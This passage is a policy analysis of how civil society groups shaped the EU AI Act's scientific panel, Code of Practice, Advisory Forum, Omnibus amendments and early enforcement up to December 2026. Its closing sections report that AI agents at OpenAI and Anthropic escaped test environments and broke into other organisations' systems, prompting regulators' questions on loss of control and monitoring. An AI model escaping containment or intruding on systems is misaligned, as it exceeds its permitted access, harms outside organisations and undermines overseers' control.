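ICCL began its campaign before the draft existed. In ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter to the Commission dated 24 September, Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan argued that AI companies had spent years funding academics and think tanks to influence regulators indirectly. They thought the Commission therefore could not meet the Act's requirement to "actively manage" conflicts of interest. They quoted David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency: "conflict of interest cannot be managed. It must be eliminated."

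Their most practical argument was that panel members' ties to AI companies could expose decisions to lawsuits. They cited a March 2024 judgment in which the drug company D&A Pharma won against the Commission and the European Medicines Agency over the impartiality of experts. If a panel member had ties to one AI company, a rival facing a fine could use the same argument to challenge the decision. The risk is greatest where the experts' advice leads directly to a measure against a company, and smaller for general advice on testing methods.

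The draft largely matched ICCL's position. According to ICCL, it required the "absence of conflict of interest" and barred experts from having "financial or other interests" in any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. ICCL praised this and asked the Commission to make two changes. It wanted the rules to state that a declared conflict made a candidate ineligible. It also wanted to amend an introductory paragraph that required the secretariat to consider "possible conflicts of interests" when assigning tasks, since there would be none to consider on a panel without conflicts.

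In March 2025 the European Commission instead dropped "absence of conflict" from its selection criteria and replaced the ban on interests with a narrower test. During their term, experts may not be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must still be impartial, and they must declare any interest that could reasonably appear to compromise them, including those of close family members. But a declared interest does not automatically exclude anyone. The secretariat must now "identify and manage" potential conflicts, an approach ICCL had said would not work.

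The new test leaves out some obvious financial ties. An expert could own shares in an AI company, or run a university laboratory the company funds, without being its employee or contractor. LexisNexis noted that work for think tanks and copyright holders would not expressly count as a conflict either. The Commission could still reject such a candidate for lack of impartiality, but it would have to judge each case individually.

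The regulation does not explain why the Commission changed the test. The most likely reason is that a strict rule would have excluded too many good candidates. Few people know how to evaluate the most advanced models, and many of those who do learned by working at or with the companies that build them. The Future of Life Institute, which was not trying to help industry, described expertise on AI risks as "generally scarce globally". The draft's wording was also very broad. Its ban on financial interests in any provider of AI systems, read literally, could have excluded a professor whose pension fund held Microsoft shares.

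ICCL expected no shortage of experts without conflicts of interest, because the EU and its member states already fund excellent academics. It suggested that if the Commission ran short, experts with conflicts could sit on the Advisory Forum instead. But the same letter quotes an American competition official, Jonathan Kanter, on how rare "a truly neutral academic expert" had become in many fields. If Kanter was right about AI, the Commission would have struggled to find 60 qualified people who met ICCL's standard, especially since it needed at least one from almost every European country.

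A strict conflict-of-interest rule might have kept useful experts off the panel. Its eventual members include Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who both used to work at OpenAI. Their knowledge of how a leading developer works is useful to a regulator that has to question such companies. Past employment would not necessarily have broken the draft's rule, but both could have been ineligible under ICCL's standard of avoiding "any appearance" of a conflict.

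The Commission was therefore right to drop the draft's wording, but it had options between a total ban and the test it chose. It could have barred panel members from holding shares directly in AI companies, or from having received research funding from them in the previous few years. Either rule would have kept most former employees eligible and ruled out the ties that a company's lawyers would find easiest to attack.

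### Who else wanted the changes

Other organisations could claim successes too. The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee represents computing professionals. Its *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024) asked for expertise beyond the technical, such as ethics, law and the behavioural sciences, and for flexibility in the limit of three experts per country when rare skills were needed. The final regulation adds "sociotechnical" expertise and knowledge of AI's impacts to the selection criteria. It also applies the national quotas only if the panel covers enough areas of expertise, although an introductory paragraph still treats three per country as a firm limit.

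The final regulation matched the comments of a European association of actuaries about as well as it matched those of nonprofits. AAE (2024) complained that the draft said too little about the panel's work beyond general-purpose models, including its help with market surveillance, and asked whether the panel could issue opinions without the Office's approval. The final regulation has an article on how national authorities can request the panel's help. This article is probably new, because every clause after it is numbered one higher than in the draft. The regulation also confirms that members can take up tasks on their own initiative. These matches are not enough to prove influence, since by that standard the actuaries would be among the most effective lobbyists in the consultation.

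National governments had more power than any of these groups. Article 68 requires the European Commission to adopt the panel's rules through the examination procedure, in which a committee of national representatives votes on the text and can block it. The Commission records the committee's favourable opinion, but not what governments asked for beforehand. Governments had their own reasons to want some of the changes. For example, the two-week deadline also covers requests from their authorities.

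The change to a simple majority is the one most likely to reflect nonprofit influence. The Future of Life Institute asked for exactly that change and gave a specific reason, and the Commission reversed its own draft within four months. The case that ICCL influenced the deadline is weaker, since governments also stood to gain from it. Without the committee's records or an explanation from the Commission, both remain plausible guesses.

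### The panel since 2025

The European Commission invited applications from 16 June to 14 September 2025, according to a Digital Policy Alert timeline. The panel therefore did not yet exist when companies' duties took effect that August. Candidates needed a PhD or equivalent experience, and the Commission listed the skills it wanted, including model evaluation, risk assessment, cybersecurity and the measurement of computing power. The Future of Life Institute had asked for a similar list in the regulation itself. It got much of the substance, but in a document that the Commission can rewrite for each new panel.

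The selection took almost nine months. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026, two months before the Office's enforcement powers began. The announcement presented the experts' industry experience as a strength.

The European Commission lists 60 members, of whom 49 are citizens of EU or EEA countries, one more than the four-fifths rule requires. Every EU country has at least one member. The other 11 members include Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian deep learning pioneer, and experts from the United States, the United Kingdom and China. The Commission has published the members' biographies and declarations of interest, so ICCL and others can check for ties to industry.

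The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher on AI risk, as chair, and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Moës has led The Future Society, one of the nonprofits that lobbied on the AI Act. Groups worried about advanced AI may therefore have gained more from the choice of members than from commenting on the rules.

On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of AI models. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that members then contributed questions to the Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked the companies about every case of a model escaping containment, and what they had changed as a result. The panel appears to have contributed its questions informally, without the 20 votes it would need to make its own request. At its first in-person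 meeting, on 23 November, the panel was still deciding the scope of its first work on subjects such as cyber risk and loss of control.

Neither the Commission's report of that meeting nor *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) mentions a qualified alert. The panel had little need for one in the autumn because the Office was already questioning both companies. An alert would matter more if the Office had missed a risk or was reluctant to act on it. But the Commission does not have to publish alerts or its responses, so the panel could have issued one without the public knowing.

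## What did civil society ask of enforcement from August 2025, and what followed?

Civil society groups wanted the Commission to apply the AI Act on time, consult them through a permanent body and use its enforcement powers early. Companies' duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025, but the Commission did not appoint the consultative body until June 2026. By early December 2026 the AI Office had sent companies formal requests for information, and the Commission was reportedly preparing its first investigations.

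### The July 2025 letters

On 3 July 2025, a month before the duties took effect, nearly 50 chief executives of major European companies asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop". Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that they wanted it to cover general-purpose models and high-risk AI systems, the Act's category for sensitive uses such as biometric identification. They argued that "unclear, overlapping" rules threatened Europe's competitiveness in AI. Newswav's *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act* reported that they wanted the extra time to prepare and to let the EU simplify the rules further.

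The complaint about time had some merit. The Code of Practice, meant to show providers how to comply, was due in early May but came out on 10 July.

On 9 July, 43 organisations and nine individual experts made the opposite request in EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). They saw no credible evidence that deregulation was necessary or would work. They also expected even "targeted changes" to the Act to grow, citing the Commission's earlier package on corporate sustainability, which they thought had diluted the laws it was supposed to simplify.

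The letter also blamed industry for part of the delay that companies were complaining about, because companies had a large role in writing the Act's technical standards, which were late. This argument was stronger for high-risk systems, which depend on those standards, than for general-purpose models, where the late document was the Code that the Commission had organised.

Most signatories were rights and consumer groups, including Amnesty International, BEUC and ECNL. The Future Society, one of the groups concerned with advanced AI, also signed.

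The Commission kept the August date, but the groups' letter probably had little influence on that decision. Days before they wrote, Agence Europe had reported, in its coverage of the chief executives' appeal, that the Commission would not consider a general grace period. A delay would also have required an amendment to the Act, which the Parliament and national governments could hardly have passed in four weeks. According to the headline, the Commission's refusal applied only "at this stage", and in November it proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems.

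Before that proposal, 31 nonprofits had repeated the request in a letter of 23 September, which Agence Europe reported in *NGOs and civil society urge European Commission not to postpone implementation*. The Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works has what appears to be the same letter on its website. Its signatories also asked the Commission to press member states to name their national authorities and give them enough resources.

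### A year without powers

For the next twelve months, companies had legal duties that the Office could not enforce. It could engage with providers informally, as Christoph explains, but a company that declined to hand over documents or open its model to testing faced no fine.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on qualified alerts from the scientific panel during the twelve-month gap. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for the first ten months. Even with an alert, the Office could not have compelled a company to answer.

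Informal supervision had mixed results. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes the Office's approach in this period as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But The Next Web reported that the Office and its external evaluators struggled to access some of the most advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that many developers published only cursory summaries of their training data, or none.

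The Commission could still act under other laws. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), it opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act in January 2026, after sexually explicit manipulated images linked to X's Grok tool appeared on the platform. That law covers online platforms, so the Commission could not use it against a dangerous model that a company had not put on one.

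### Complaints about the Code of Practice

The Office had no formal powers, so it relied heavily on the Code of Practice to influence companies. The dispute over who would shape the Code had begun in July 2024, when a group of MEPs objected to the Commission's plan to involve only model providers at first. In ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024), they warned that dominant companies could define the rules "on their own terms". The Commission then appointed thirteen experts to write the Code and gathered comments through plenary sessions and workshops.

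Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl argued in an April 2025 report that large technology companies had pressed the Commission to weaken the AI Code of Practice. They also claimed that these companies had more access to the drafting than other participants, which the Commission denied. Kroet (2025) covered the report in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*.

The most specific complaint about the content concerned fundamental rights. In spring 2025, seven MEPs who had helped negotiate the Act wrote to Virkkunen to object that, in the third draft, assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

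The final Code only partly answered them. It requires providers of the most capable models to assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also consider fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, but they have much more discretion over whether to treat those risks as systemic. The four named risks are close to the priorities of groups concerned with advanced AI, so the Code served those groups better than it served the rights groups. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reported that Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, two of the Parliament's leading members on AI, accepted the Code as a compromise that offered a "first level of protection" but worried about how it would work in practice.

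### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In June 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl made a narrower complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions, about the contractors supporting the drafting for the Commission: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. Kroet (2025) set out the case against the two consultancies in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. Wavestone had announced in 2023 that it would help French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot, and it received a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to the Accenture group, which earns substantial revenue from generative AI services.

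The groups had a good argument under the Commission's own tender terms, which excluded firms with conflicting interests that "may negatively affect the contract performance". This meant they did not need to show that anyone had slanted the Code. They also cited a 2020 case in which the Ombudsman had warned about giving policy contracts to firms with a stake in the market concerned. But the experts wrote the Code and the consultancies only supported them, so evidence of a conflict would not by itself show that the text was biased.

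The two groups said they had raised their concerns with the Commission before complaining and received no response, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). The complaint does not seem to have achieved much. In The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, described three ongoing AI inquiries in spring 2026, none of them about the consultancies. She had probably closed the matter by then or never opened an inquiry. The Commission published the Code about five weeks after the complaint, too soon for an inquiry to affect it.

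Other complaints got further. One of the three inquiries followed a separate complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory about how the Commission oversees the bodies that write AI standards. Another began on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. It followed an MEP's complaint that the Code sometimes exempts providers from recording the energy used to develop a model, although the Act requires them to keep that information. The Ombudswoman asked the Commission to clarify this. An Ombudsman can only recommend changes, but a mismatch between the Code and the law is easier to correct than a contract a consultancy has already completed.

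### Waiting for the Advisory Forum

The Act provided for an Advisory Forum as a formal way for civil society to be heard. On 4 July 2024, more than 30 civil society organisations sent recommendations on how the Forum should work. A year later, according to EDRi's joint letter, the Office had not addressed them, and the Forum did not exist.

The Commission closed a call for members of the Forum in September 2025 and then gave little information about its progress. On 29 April 2026, 30 organisations and five individual researchers complained to Lucilla Sioli, the head of the Office, in a letter published by ECNL (2026). They had asked the Office several times for a timetable and had not received enough information. They asked the Office to set up the Forum as a priority, explain the process, and support civil society participation outside the Forum.

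The signatories mainly argued that, without the Forum, influence depended on contacts in Brussels and knowledge of how its institutions work, which many groups representing disabled people, migrants or ethnic minorities do not have. Small organisations also need predictable dates to raise money and free up staff. ECNL's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026) added that the Commission had discussed its proposed changes to the Act in "Reality Checks" with a small group made up mostly of industry representatives. The most serious consequence of the delay was that the Forum could not examine those changes before the Commission proposed them.

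The Commission appointed the Forum on 1 June 2026, 33 days after the letter. The letter may have helped, but the Commission appointed the scientific panel on the same day, and the start of the Commission's enforcement powers two months later explains the timing at least as well.

The Forum gives nonprofits a regular place but no control, since they share it with companies and academics, and EU agencies such as the Agency for Fundamental Rights have permanent roles. Uuk reports that members elected two co-chairs at the second meeting, on 16 November. Laura Lázaro Cabrera, of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, represents non-commercial members, and Catarina Santos Nunes, of the Portuguese company Starkdata, represents commercial ones. Lázaro Cabrera's organisation had signed both the July 2025 letter and the April 2026 protest. The Code was 16 months old and the amended Act was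 already law when the Forum adopted its rules of procedure at the same meeting. It was still choosing between AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for its advice.

### What the Omnibus changed

In November 2025, the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It gave companies much of the delay they had wanted for high-risk systems but did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

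| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Office's powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk AI systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

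The companies had asked for a two-year delay and got 16 months for most high-risk systems and a year for those in products. The EU reopened the Act although civil society had asked it not to. On 15 April 2026, in a letter published by EDRi, 41 organisations asked the Parliament and national governments to reject the whole package. They complained that the Commission had proposed far more than technical changes without an impact assessment or adequate consultation. They saw one improvement, which was that both the Parliament and the Council had put back a requirement the Commission had wanted to drop. Companies would still have to register systems that they themselves judged not to be high-risk, though with less information.

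The Omnibus also gave the Office the wider supervisory role that the Commission had proposed. According to the European Commission, the Office now supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, as well as systems whose provider also makes the underlying model. It therefore supervises OpenAI's own chatbot, while a chatbot that a bank builds on an OpenAI model normally stays with a national authority. This was awkward for the groups that had campaigned for independent national authorities, because it moved part of those authorities' work to the Commission.

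Governments also argued over how much discretion the Office should have in these cases. An early Council draft would have required it to open proceedings whenever it had a reasonable suspicion. A later draft only allowed it to do so, as Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reported, but added detailed powers to inspect companies' premises and documents. Discretion lets a small office concentrate on serious cases, but it also makes it easier for the Commission to avoid a case for political reasons.

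### From dialogue to formal requests

In July 2026, shortly before the Office's powers began, researchers and civil society organisations published an open letter urging Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Virkkunen to use those powers "with confidence and resolve". SaferAI was among the organisations behind it, and The Next Web reported that think tanks, MEPs and dozens of AI experts signed it. The signatories argued that the regime's credibility depended on the Commission's willingness to impose penalties. The request was pointed because Donald Trump had just threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price" for fining Google under another digital law.

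In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), SaferAI's policy lead, Chloé Touzet, said she wanted the request on record before the Office made its first decisions because she expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years". She advised the Office to concentrate its few staff on the handful of companies with the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks, and not to wait for a major incident. A Commission official told Soares that the Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

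Dialogue and enforcement can work together if companies believe the Office will act when talking fails. On 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, the Office sent its first formal requests for information. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevented people or AI from stealing a model, what access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. The Office asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal requests.

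Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. This gives companies a reason to cooperate early, but it also makes the Office's work harder to judge from outside, since nonprofits cannot see what a company said informally or tell whether the Office was right to accept it.

Nonprofits also have no dedicated way to complain about a general-purpose model. The Office's public complaint tool covers AI systems it supervises, such as a company's own chatbot. Its channel for complaints about models is for businesses that build on them, and its whistleblower tool is for people who work with providers. Nonprofits can still write to the Office, as many had been doing for two years.

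The Office acted about as quickly as the open letter had asked, although a request for information is the mildest of its formal powers. Events that summer are a more likely cause than the letter. AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, which gave the Commission a strong reason of its own to ask about security.

Those two companies had voluntarily given the Office documents, but it judged the documents insufficient and then sent formal requests, according to a report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November the Commission asked for more information, including whether the incidents had affected the EU and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

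That month The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French group CeSIA asked EU leaders to ensure that the Office would go further if necessary, from testing models to fining companies and removing models from the market. According to Uuk, they also wanted the EU to be able to verify what companies say about their own models. That is reasonable, because when the Office requests information, it mostly gets a company's own account of what went wrong.

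Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

A formal case would face a serious legal obstacle, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers doubt that the Act covers incidents during internal tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk. That argument would be stronger if the company had already released the model when the incident happened. If the Commission loses on this point, the Office could have trouble acting on dangerous behaviour inside a laboratory,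 even with more staff.
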